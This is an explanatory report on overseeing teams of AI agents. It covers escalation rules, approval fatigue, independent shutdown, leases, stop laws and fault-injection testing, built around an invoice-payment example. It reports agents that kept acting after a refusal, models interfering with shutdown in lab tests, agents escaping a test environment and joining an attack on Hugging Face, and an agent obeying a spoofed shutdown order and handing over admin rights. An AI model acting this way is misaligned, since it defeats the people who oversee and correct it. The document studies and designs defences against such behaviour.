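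A refusal has to be just as clear. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent continued another way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the term "intervention or handoff failure" for attempts to stop or escalate that don't restore human control. So if the manager refuses to pay invoice 118, the refusal should cover every way of paying it, as a circuit breaker should.

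### When a person is worth asking

A simple rule compares what a review is likely to save with what it costs. Let q be the chance that the action is wrong, r the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is qL. With one, the expected cost is c + q(1 − r)L. The review is worthwhile when

q × r × L > c.

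Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each review costs 5. For a possible loss of 4,500, the expected saving from a review is 0.02 × 0.8 × 4,500 = 72, so the harness should request one. For a possible loss of 50, the expected saving is only 0.8, so the harness should skip the review. A review is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds 312.50. This calculation leaves out the cost of reviewers blocking good payments.

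The rule depends on an accurate estimate of q. If the agent puts the chance of error at 0.1% when it is really 2%, the calculated saving drops from 72 to 3.6 and the payment goes out without a review. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which a weaker model passes a task to a stronger one when the expected benefit is high enough. In simulations, the method failed when the weaker model's confidence poorly matched how often the model was right.

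*LEASH* (2026) ranks tasks by uncertainty and escalates a chosen share of them, so it doesn't need exact probabilities. Each task is ranked by its most uncertain step, since one bad step may be enough to need help. Choosing the share controls how many tasks reach the reviewer, but a task in which the agent misreads an invoice with full confidence still ranks near the bottom.

Observable warning signs are safer triggers than an agent's confidence, although models don't always act on them. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), two small Qwen3 models made the right decision in 91% of ordinary cases, but one missed 97% of the cases that required escalation and the other missed 46%. They did worst when the information conflicted. They often mentioned the warning sign in their written reasons but still failed to escalate. For the invoice, ordinary code should escalate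 whenever the amount differs from the purchase order, however confident the reader is.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

The value of r can also be much lower than 80%. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline called approval fatigue.

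If payment reviewers became less reliable in the same way, the expected saving from reviewing a payment with a possible loss of 4,500 would drop from 15.3 early in the session to 4.5 later, which is less than the review costs. The payment would still carry an expected loss of 90, so the harness would need a better check rather than fewer checks. Every unnecessary request also makes the next review less reliable, which the rule doesn't account for when it treats each decision separately.

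The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people with more at stake might do better. But ordinary use shows signs of the same problem. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few broad decisions than to a long series of commands. Plans may also need changes more often.

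Many people stop reviewing individual actions. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file damage. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that about 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval and that the share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it, which works only if they notice a problem before the action takes effect.

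Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with testers. The reviewer is now the default for many customers, and the system returns to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and clearly dangerous commands are easier to judge than ambiguous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, used deliberately ambiguous requests. It found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because the system didn't check file edits.

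### Whether agents ask for help

An agent can also ask for help itself if it notices that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions in its instructions. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated person, who gave the missing information only if the question addressed a real gap.

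With complete instructions, the models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. GPT models rarely asked, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on database tasks, but its questions were often too broad. Both habits lower the benchmark's score, which combines recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about) with precision (the share of its questions that address a real gap). An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, for a combined score of 14.5%.

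Newer models do much better. On the December 2026 ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder scores about 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Some of the rise may come from changes in the testing, because Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38%, up from 24% in the paper. Training can improve this skill directly. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking well, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't been trained on.

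Each of these tests contains a deliberate gap that an agent can discover by working on the task. An agent that swaps two digits when reading an invoice doesn't notice a gap, so it has no reason to ask.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

In a team, each agent may do its own part and leave a problem with the overall result to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

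With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete system, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's average advantage of 24 points across the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

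Requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably help. A likely reason is that the ordinary teams usually had nothing to report, because an agent observed a harmful result in only about 27% of runs.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. The share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone.

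The results were weaker on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The safety lead alone made no clear difference, but the lead and document together raised the safety score by 8.5 points. The study tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

The invoice team has the same weakness, because the checker is responsible only for comparing the payment with the summary. A person or agent has to be responsible for making sure the company pays the amount it owes, and needs access to the PDF and purchase order and the authority to hold the payment.

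### Reviewers that share the worker's errors

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. Two independent reviewers that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 1 − 0.2² = 96%. But suppose each still catches 80% overall, and 15% of errors are invisible to both because the reviewers run on the same model. Together they catch only about 85%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind can't raise the total above 85%.

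With a loss of 4,500 and an error rate of 2%, an independent second reviewer saves an expected 14.4. A second reviewer with a shared blind spot saves only about 4.2, which is less than the review cost of 5.

People and models can have trouble spotting the same errors. In Anthropic's study, human testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the reviewer's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

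Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents review one another's work, in some cases with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap on either programming task. Shared blind spots may have contributed, but the study had no reviewers from another model family for comparison.

### When nobody answers

A request for help can go unanswered because it arrives at night or too many others are waiting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". If agents send 30 requests an hour and each takes three minutes to answer, one person can answer only 20 an hour, and the backlog reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour day. A harness should therefore limit the number of pending requests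 and, once it reaches that limit, start no new work that is likely to need approval.

An agent can often do other parts of its task while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, getting an answer and delaying the task. Agents can keep searching for the missing information and withdraw a question if they find the answer first.

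Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that a purchase order is in the archive, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. After two failures, the third has only a 10% chance. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask a person early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer.

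The researchers prove that ranking each question separately can't always give the best order, because answering one delays the others. Their method estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, it cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The researchers assume that the person's answers are always correct, so their model doesn't include approval fatigue.

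The harness also needs a rule for when nobody answers by the deadline. Neither Wei's design nor Zhu's treats silence as approval. Wei's design cancels a step that has waited a fixed time for a person. Zhu's design allows only reversible work approved in advance to continue while people are offline, and puts riskier decisions in a queue or stops the task.

The best default depends on what would happen during the wait. If the payment is still in the outbox, the harness can hold it and let the agents prepare other invoices. If the bank is about to pay the wrong amount, waiting does harm, so the company should authorise the harness in advance to cancel the instruction, as in the example handoff. If the harness can neither cancel the payment nor determine whether more wrong payments will follow, it should stop the payer and contact a second person.

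A late answer needs checking too. If the manager approves Friday's payment request on Monday, another employee may already have paid the invoice or the supplier may have corrected it. The harness should recheck the amount and the payment's status before it acts, and ask again if either has changed.

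## Shutdown that does not depend on the agents

If the payer keeps sending wrong payments and nobody answers the escalation request, the company has to stop it from outside. A circuit breaker automatically cuts off one failing component, while an independent shutdown can also end a whole task, a group of agents or everything the company's agents are doing, without their cooperation.

### What makes a shutdown independent

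An independent shutdown does not depend on any agent's cooperation, a working orchestrator, or databases and passwords that may have failed. Telling the payer to stop isn't enough, because the payer has to read the message and act on it.

Ordinary faults are enough to justify these requirements. An agent waiting for a slow tool call doesn't read new messages. A crashed orchestrator can't pass an instruction to its team. If the only list of running agents is in a database that has gone down, nobody can look up what to stop. If administrators log in through the same identity service as the agents, an outage there can lock out the people who need to intervene.

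Zhu deals with database failures by giving the control panel its own small store. The store holds the active leases, the current policy versions, the formats of valid commands and the stop switch, so a person can revoke leases even when the log and the other records are unavailable.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on halting AI systems, reviews laboratory tests in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The situations were contrived, and the tests don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

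A model's output has no effect until the harness carries it out. Perez points out that the harness is conventional software, so people can stop it by conventional means, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. These methods work whatever the model writes.

### Six places to stop an agent

Perez lists six places where somebody can halt a running agent. Different companies usually control them, and halting the agent at any one of them leaves something running. The table applies the list to the payer.

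| Place | Who usually controls it | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | New instructions from the model | Payments that the model has already requested |
| The interface to tools | The company using the agent | Calls to the blocked tool | The harness, which may retry or use another tool |
| The agent's server | The company or its cloud provider | The harness on that server | The model, and any copy of the harness that starts elsewhere |
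| The model's servers | Model provider | Replies to the harness | The harness, with tool calls already under way |
| The hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Computing on those processors | Programs on other processors |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | All equipment at that site | Equipment at other sites |

Stopping the model and stopping its servers overlap. A provider could refuse requests from one customer's account or take down the servers, which would cut off everyone who uses them.

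The best first step is to block the payer's access to the bank interface, because that is the last thing between the agent and the money. The company can then shut down the agent's server, which also ends any retries and background programs there. Stopping only the model is less effective, because the harness may still send approved payments from its queue. Cutting the power should come last, since it can corrupt the log that the company needs afterwards.

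None of these shutdown methods reverses a completed payment or cancels one the bank has scheduled for tomorrow. The company has to cancel scheduled payments separately and arrange compensation for completed ones.

### Leases that expire by themselves

A lease limits how long an agent can keep acting if nobody can reach it. In Zhu's design, each lease contains eight items:

γ = ⟨a, τ, P, Q, b, t₀, t_exp, q⟩.

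Here a is the agent, τ is its task, P is what the agent may access, Q is what it may change or approve, and b is its budget. The lease runs from t₀ to t_exp, and q is a handle the system uses to revoke the lease early.

A lease ends when the task finishes, the time runs out, the agent exceeds its budget or somebody orders a stop. It also ends if the agent misses a heartbeat, a short signal sent at regular intervals to show that a program is still running. A heartbeat does not measure the quality of the work. An agent about to pay 9,400 instead of 4,900 can still send every heartbeat on time.

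Revoking a lease can take effect at once, but the order has to reach the component that checks leases. Expiry needs only a working clock in that component. A gateway between the payer and the bank should check the lease and hold the bank password, because a bug in the payer's own program could make it skip the check.

Suppose leases last 60 seconds and the payer starts one payment every 10 seconds. Just after a renewal, a network fault cuts the payer and its gateway off from the control panel but not from the bank. No revocation can reach them, so the payer can start about six more payments before its lease expires. At 4,900 each, they total 29,400. In general, a payer that starts one payment every d seconds can start about L/d more when its lease has L seconds left.

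A call sent before the lease expires can finish after it. If the payer sends a request at second 59 and the bank takes 30 seconds to process it, the money leaves at second 89. The company should allow for a delay equal to the full lease plus the longest call.

With a 10-second lease, the payer could start only about one more payment, but a 15-second network fault would also stop every healthy payer. A budget can limit the damage without shortening the lease. If each lease allows two payments, the gateway refuses the third, even with half a minute left on the lease.

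Perez also recommends a delay before some irreversible actions take effect. If the bank held every payment for ten minutes, the company could still cancel all six, provided it regained contact with the bank's cancellation service in time.

Some researchers have proposed building leases into hardware, so that processors stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. Perez notes that this reverses the usual default, in which equipment runs until somebody stops it. The value of a lease would depend on who decides whether to renew it and what evidence they have.

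### A guarantee and its assumptions

Zhu states as a proposition that revoking all active leases and issuing no new ones prevents agents from making any further changes. This guarantee holds if every action that matters has to pass through the layer that checks leases, and nobody can forge a lease that has expired or been revoked.

The layer accepts a change only if the agent has an active lease. After the shutdown no agent has one, so the layer rejects every change. Engineers call such a system "fail-closed" because it refuses any action it can't confirm is allowed.

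The difficult part is making the first assumption true. According to Zhu, shared passwords, administrators' mistakes, compromised control software and unnoticed side channels can all break it. For example, a background program an agent started earlier could keep making payments without a lease if it could reach the bank directly. The proposition also covers only later changes, so it doesn't apply to a payment the layer accepted a second before the shutdown.

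Failing closed can also stop agents that are working correctly. If the control panel crashes, it can't renew any leases, so every agent stops within 60 seconds. A backup control panel would make such stops less common, but the company would then have to make sure that both panels enforce the same revocations.

### Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator

Stopping an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has started. If it has given invoices to ten readers, each reader has its own context and lease, and can keep working after nothing is left to receive the results. In programming, a process that is still running after its parent has ended is called an orphan.

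One remedy is recursive shutdown. The harness records which agent started which, and when it stops one agent it also stops everything below it. The record has to be stored outside the orchestrator, which may have crashed. The harness should also block new agents from starting before it stops the existing ones. Otherwise an agent could start another after the harness had checked that branch of the tree.

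Lifespan limits help if the record is incomplete, but they have to run from the start of the original task. If every new agent received a fresh 60 seconds, an agent could start a successor at second 59, the successor could do the same, and the chain could go on forever. A sub-agent's lease should therefore end no later than its parent's. If the parent's lease isn't renewed, the whole branch stops within one lease period, apart from calls already in progress.

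A population cap limits how many agents can exist at once. If each agent may start three helpers, one orchestrator can produce a team of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents over four generations. A cap of 20 for the whole team would prevent this over any number of generations. Zhu also gives sub-agents only part of their parent's permissions and doesn't let them expand their own, but reports no measurements of how quickly or completely a shutdown reaches them.

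These methods work only where the company controls the harness. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems shared by several organisations, and systems on the open internet. An organisation can act on every agent without anyone else's help only in the first kind. If the invoice team asks a supplier's agent to correct an invoice, the company can stop its own side of the exchange, but the supplier has to stop its agent.

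Voluntary cooperation can help, as it did when antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. But Perez quotes a participant as recalling that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Companies whose agents work together could agree by contract how each will respond to a request to stop.

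### Who may stop what

Zhu's design has three sizes of shutdown, with stricter rules for the larger ones.

| What stops | Who may order it |
|---|---|
| One task | The agent doing the task, or a monitoring agent |
| A group of agents | A reviewing agent, or a person or automatic safety rule if the reviewing agent has failed |
| The whole organisation | Only a person, with a single action that is always available |

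Stopping one task by mistake usually does little harm, so it is reasonable to let agents order it. The shutdown is still independent as long as a person can also stop the task without them. The group stop would not be independent if it always needed a reviewing agent's approval, so the alternative routes matter.

Allowing only people to stop the whole organisation prevents a faulty agent from shutting it down, but people take time to reach. If nobody responds for ten minutes, the payer can send 60 payments. The company should have an automatic rule that stops the payer's group while it tries to reach someone. Zhu also describes an organisation-wide circuit breaker for faults that affect several groups, but doesn't explain how this fits with the rule that only a person may stop the organisation.

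### Stopping partway through a task

An abrupt stop can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process controls heat and pressure, so a sudden halt could release toxic gas. A machinery standard therefore distinguishes cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

In Zhu's design, as in a scoped restart, a preset rule determines whether tool calls still in progress when a lease ends are allowed to finish. The harness can safely cancel a document search. But once a payment request has reached the bank, cancelling the call may only prevent the harness from receiving the reply, so letting the call finish and recording the result is usually better. In a batch of 50 payments, the harness could finish the current one and hold back the rest. Each rule also needs a time limit, or one stuck call could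 delay the shutdown indefinitely.

The best moment to stop is before the request leaves. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, divides an agent's work into seven points at which a control system can intervene. One part of the system, or "plane", decides whether the agent may proceed. The other four carry out that decision through the network, user identities, the machines that run the agent and the data. For the payer, the seven points would be:

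1. Plan formation: the payer plans to pay invoice 118.
2. Context retrieval: it requests the reader's summary.
3. Tool selection: it chooses the bank's payment tool.
4. Argument generation: it fills in the supplier and the amount.
5. Action commit: the request goes to the bank.
6. Output return: the bank's reply comes back.
7. Audit emission: the system completes its record of the action.

Action commit is the last point at which the system can prevent the payment without needing compensation afterwards. A shutdown should block everything up to that point but leave the later steps working, so that the bank's reply still reaches the log.

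Besides allowing or refusing an action, the system can pause the agent, escalate the decision, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, or roll back an action already taken. Pausing would suit a payment agent whose amounts look suspicious, because the company may need only a few minutes to check them.

Tallam's design also fails closed, so an action doesn't go ahead if a plane that must approve or enforce it is unavailable. For low-stakes actions, the design allows some enforcement to happen afterwards, with a rollback if it fails, but this exception is unsuitable for payments.

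The evidence for the design covers only its decision-making core, and Tallam leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work. The core took a few microseconds per decision, which is negligible compared with a model call, so checking every step need not slow agents down much.

### What to save for the restart

The control panel's list of leases may be enough to stop the team, but to restart it, the company also needs to know which tool calls were in progress and whether they took effect. It needs the idempotency keys of unconfirmed payments, the contents of the outbox, and a list of sub-agents and scheduled jobs. The record should also include who ordered the stop and why, and agents shouldn't be able to change it. Keeping a copy at another site protects the record against a power cut.

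Before restarting, the company should compare its records with the bank's and fix the fault that led to the shutdown. It should then issue new leases instead of reactivating the old ones, because the tasks or approvals behind them may no longer be valid. The agents can start in the same order as in a scoped restart, with the payer last.

Somebody also has to decide when it is safe to resume, and the company should choose that person before an emergency. It makes sense to require more evidence for a restart than for a stop, since a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm, while a mistaken stop usually wastes time.

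### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to let the people who oversee it intervene or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must stop in a safe state.

That duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification.
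- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

From the same dates, Article 26 will require an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, even when the organisation is following the provider's instructions. Paying suppliers' invoices probably isn't a high-risk use, so neither duty is likely to cover the invoice team.

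Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or require the stop to be independent of the system. One of the Act's introductory passages, which isn't binding by itself, mentions built-in limits that the system can't override.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The low number partly reflects the choice of documents, since 13 of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots and nine are technical standards or company frameworks. Perez also found that only three of the seven apply to a running system, while the other four concern a service or the right to use it.

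Besides the EU's Act, the three include a Korean law and Vietnam's AI law. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless there is a good reason not to. Vietnam's law has been in force since March 2026. After a serious incident, it requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system, and it lets government agencies order a suspension or recall.

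Perez found no AI-specific US law that lets an authority halt a running system. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law lets the office that receives the report stop the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but it has not become law.

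None of the laws provides for stopping an agent in several places at once or sets the order in which to do it. None covers the processors, the power supply or the servers on which a company runs its agents, and none specifies who may approve a restart. The EU's duty to suspend has a further weakness: the organisation using the system judges for itself whether there is a risk, relying heavily on information from the provider.

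Perez proposes requiring everyone who controls one of the six places to maintain a working way to stop agents there. In an emergency, a public agency could order them to use it. The order would have a time limit and written reasons, and would be reviewed quickly. Until such a law exists, a company that runs agents has to make its own shutdown arrangements with its model and cloud providers, including how fast each will act.

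### Unnecessary and malicious stops

Shutting down a system can harm the people who depend on it. If an agent controls a desalination plant's power supply, stopping the agent may leave the plant unable to run for days. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez suggests that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a minimum service when AI is unavailable. For the invoice team, this could mean that a clerk can still pay urgent bills by hand.

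An attacker can also exploit the shutdown order. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator rights. The gateway or control panel, rather than the agent, should therefore verify who is giving the order and whether that person has authority over the agent, because the agent might accept a false order or reject a genuine one.

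The software that carries out a shutdown needs protection too. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's emergency shutdown controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A company should keep its stop switch on a separate system with its own passwords, and allow very few people to change it.

Too much caution about misuse can make an emergency stop useless. Washington's transit authority did not publicise the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A company could keep the stop easy to use and still limit misuse by letting any employee pause the payer briefly, but requiring a smaller group to approve a longer shutdown. A false alarm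 would then interrupt payments for only a few minutes.

### Shutdowns so far

Past incidents suggest that a working stop is often missing. Perez had two language models from different companies classify 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, using rules fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nothing stopped the system. Among the incidents where a stop would have been possible but didn't exist, those involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system. In others, such as fraud and deepfakes, people could usually intervene in some way, but nobody had clear authority to do so.

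The 80% figure doesn't measure how often stop mechanisms fail. The database collects reports of harm, so it probably misses many cases in which an early stop prevented harm. It also goes back to 2003, and many of the systems in it were very different from teams of agents.

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block a known way around the model's safeguards.

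The withdrawal shows that a provider can stop a model for all its users. Any team of agents that relied on those models would have lost them partway through its work, even if its agents had done nothing wrong. A company therefore needs harness code that can record a bank's reply and hold unfinished payments without calling a model.

In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack and shut it out without help from OpenAI or the agents, before anyone knew where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. However, such a defence protects only the organisation that has it, and stopping the agents themselves requires someone who controls their servers, tools or model. Because the agents had coordinated through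 a shared store of software components, Perez suggests that such channels are a seventh place to intervene.

There appears to be no published drill in which a company shut down a working team of agents and measured how many of their actions still took effect. The closest evidence that preparation helps comes from an escalator in a Boston-area station. In February 2026, riders passed a man trapped in it for more than 20 minutes without pressing the emergency button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents can't establish that the campaign caused the faster response, but a company can easily tell its staff where the stop control is and who may use it.

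## Testing whether a team recovers

A company can test its recovery mechanisms before it needs them through fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and measuring how the system responds. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them. Chaos engineering is fault injection in a live system, as *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains. If the agents can pay suppliers, testing a copy of the team with a simulated bank is safer than testing the live system.

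### Breaking one thing at a time

For the invoice team, a tester could change 4,900 to 9,400 in the reader's summary and leave everything else alone. The tester would then check:

- Detection: does any agent or program notice the wrong amount?
- Containment: how many other agents and files take it up?
- Recovery: does the team return to a valid state?
- Leftover damage: what is still wrong afterwards, such as an overpayment that nobody has reclaimed?

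The tester also needs matching runs without the fault, because agents often fail anyway. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, repeated 54 successful runs of agent teams three times each. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed with no injected faults.

The injected fault also has to take effect. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, scheduled 16,200 faults in messages between agents, but 318 never took effect, so the researchers left those runs out. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected fault in the run's ordinary record, so a tester can confirm the fault and follow its effects.

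In *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, AWS recommends running fault-injection tests at least once a month and deciding beforehand what counts as passing, including how long recovery may take.

### Infrastructure faults and content faults

An infrastructure fault affects how a request or reply travels, for example when a tool times out or returns malformed data. A content fault leaves the message readable but makes it false or incomplete. Agents handle infrastructure faults much better, probably because the harness or model gets a visible sign that something went wrong.

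*AgentCheck* (2026) reports tests of five single-agent setups, with ten runs for each kind of fault. The setups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 runs when the tool itself failed, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference in teams. They called a failure silent if the run continued after the fault without any immediate sign of trouble and later failed. When a message lost some of its content but stayed readable, 76.2% of the failures were silent. When the final handoff of evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, none of the failures were silent.

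Content faults are also hard to diagnose afterwards. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested language models on 275 records from five agent systems, with the labels of the injected faults removed. The models were poor at identifying the type of fault and its location.

### What to measure

Suppose a tester injects N faults, one per run. The measures below cover how fast the team recovers and what state it ends up in.

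| Measure | How to calculate it | For the invoice team |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recovery | Time from the injected fault to the next valid state | From the wrong summary until every record shows 4,900 |
| Work lost | Cost of sound work that the team discards or repeats | Other invoices that a restarted payer has to process again |
| Share restored | Runs that return to a valid state, divided by N | Runs in which the supplier gets 4,900 once and the records agree |
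| Duplicated effects | Extra outside actions, divided by N | Second payments |
| Invalid downstream items | Items that depend on the fault and remain in use, divided by N | Approvals and forecasts still based on 9,400 |

A test of recovery time needs a deadline, because some runs never recover. If a team recovers from 10 faults out of 100 in two seconds each, and never from the other 90, its average recovery time is two seconds when only the recoveries are counted. With a five-minute deadline, the test would also report that the team recovered from only 10% of faults in time.

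*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a team reacts to a fault, how often that reaction corrects it, and how often the task then succeeds. The last two figures count only runs in which the team reacted. If a team reacts to 50 of 100 faults, corrects 40 and finishes 30 tasks, its success rate is 60%, because the measure excludes the 50 runs in which it didn't react.

### When a completed task hides a failure

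Suppose the tester blocks the bank's reply after a payment of 4,900, and the restarted payer pays again. The invoice's status then changes to "paid" and the run ends. A benchmark that checks only the status would mark the run as a success, but the company has paid 9,800. The tester has to count payments in the bank's records to catch this.

A correct answer can also hide errors inside the team. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, every run with an injected fault completed its task, yet in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The final answers were still correct because the teams had a second route for the evidence. The same mistake could do harm in a task without one.

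Sometimes a team guesses well. Luan and colleagues describe a task in which a team had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The web pages it retrieved didn't contain the observations. On a rerun, the team answered 30%, noting that it had relied on general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

### Fast recovery and correct recovery

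Operators of conventional systems often report mean time to recovery, the average time needed to restore service. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts this measure to teams of agents. Its formula measures the time from when the system detects a fault to when "reasoning coherence" returns, so if an error goes unnoticed for an hour, that hour is not counted. Elsewhere, the paper lists detection time as part of recovery, which conflicts with the formula.

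To demonstrate the measure, Or ran a small LangGraph program 200 times. The program searched a collection of news articles for phrases such as "rollback sandbox audit snapshots" and scored how closely the best article matched. A score below 0.6 counted as a fault, and the program also introduced some faults at random. It then picked one of four recovery actions by weighted random choice and simulated how long the action would take.

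The median recovery took 6.21 seconds. Retrying a tool was fastest, at 4.46 seconds, and human approval was slowest, at 12.22 seconds. These figures mostly reflect the delays that Or chose, so they don't show how long real teams or people would take. Or also didn't check whether the program found a better article or gave a correct answer after recovering.

One of the paper's conclusions is wrong by its own formulas. The average time between faults was 6.73 seconds, and Or calculates a recovery ratio of

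1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077.

Or takes this to mean that the program spent about 8% of its time on recovery. But the paper defines the share of time spent working normally as

6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 52%,

so recovery took up about 48%.

Recovery time is still useful alongside a check of the result. By recovery time alone, a harness that restarts the invoice reader in two seconds but lets it reload the wrong amount, 9,400, from the note would score better than a clerk who takes ten minutes to find the right amount.

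### Which teams withstand faults

IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* is an open-source tool that changes the replies agents get from their language models. It can return an error, delay a reply, cut it short or corrupt its text, either once or repeatedly. The developers tested five agent systems with four models and 65 fault settings.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, AgentChaos lowered the success rate of MapCoder, a team that works in a fixed sequence, by 46 to 49 percentage points. Three other teams lost 15 to 24 points. MapCoder lost the most with every model, but the ranking of the other teams varied. A team of debating agents lost the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. The figures therefore support the developers' conclusion that the ranking is the same for every model only in MapCoder's case.

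Cutting replies short caused the largest losses. Attempts to diagnose this fault from the agents' output were right only 4.3% of the time, because a shortened reply can look like an ordinary model mistake.

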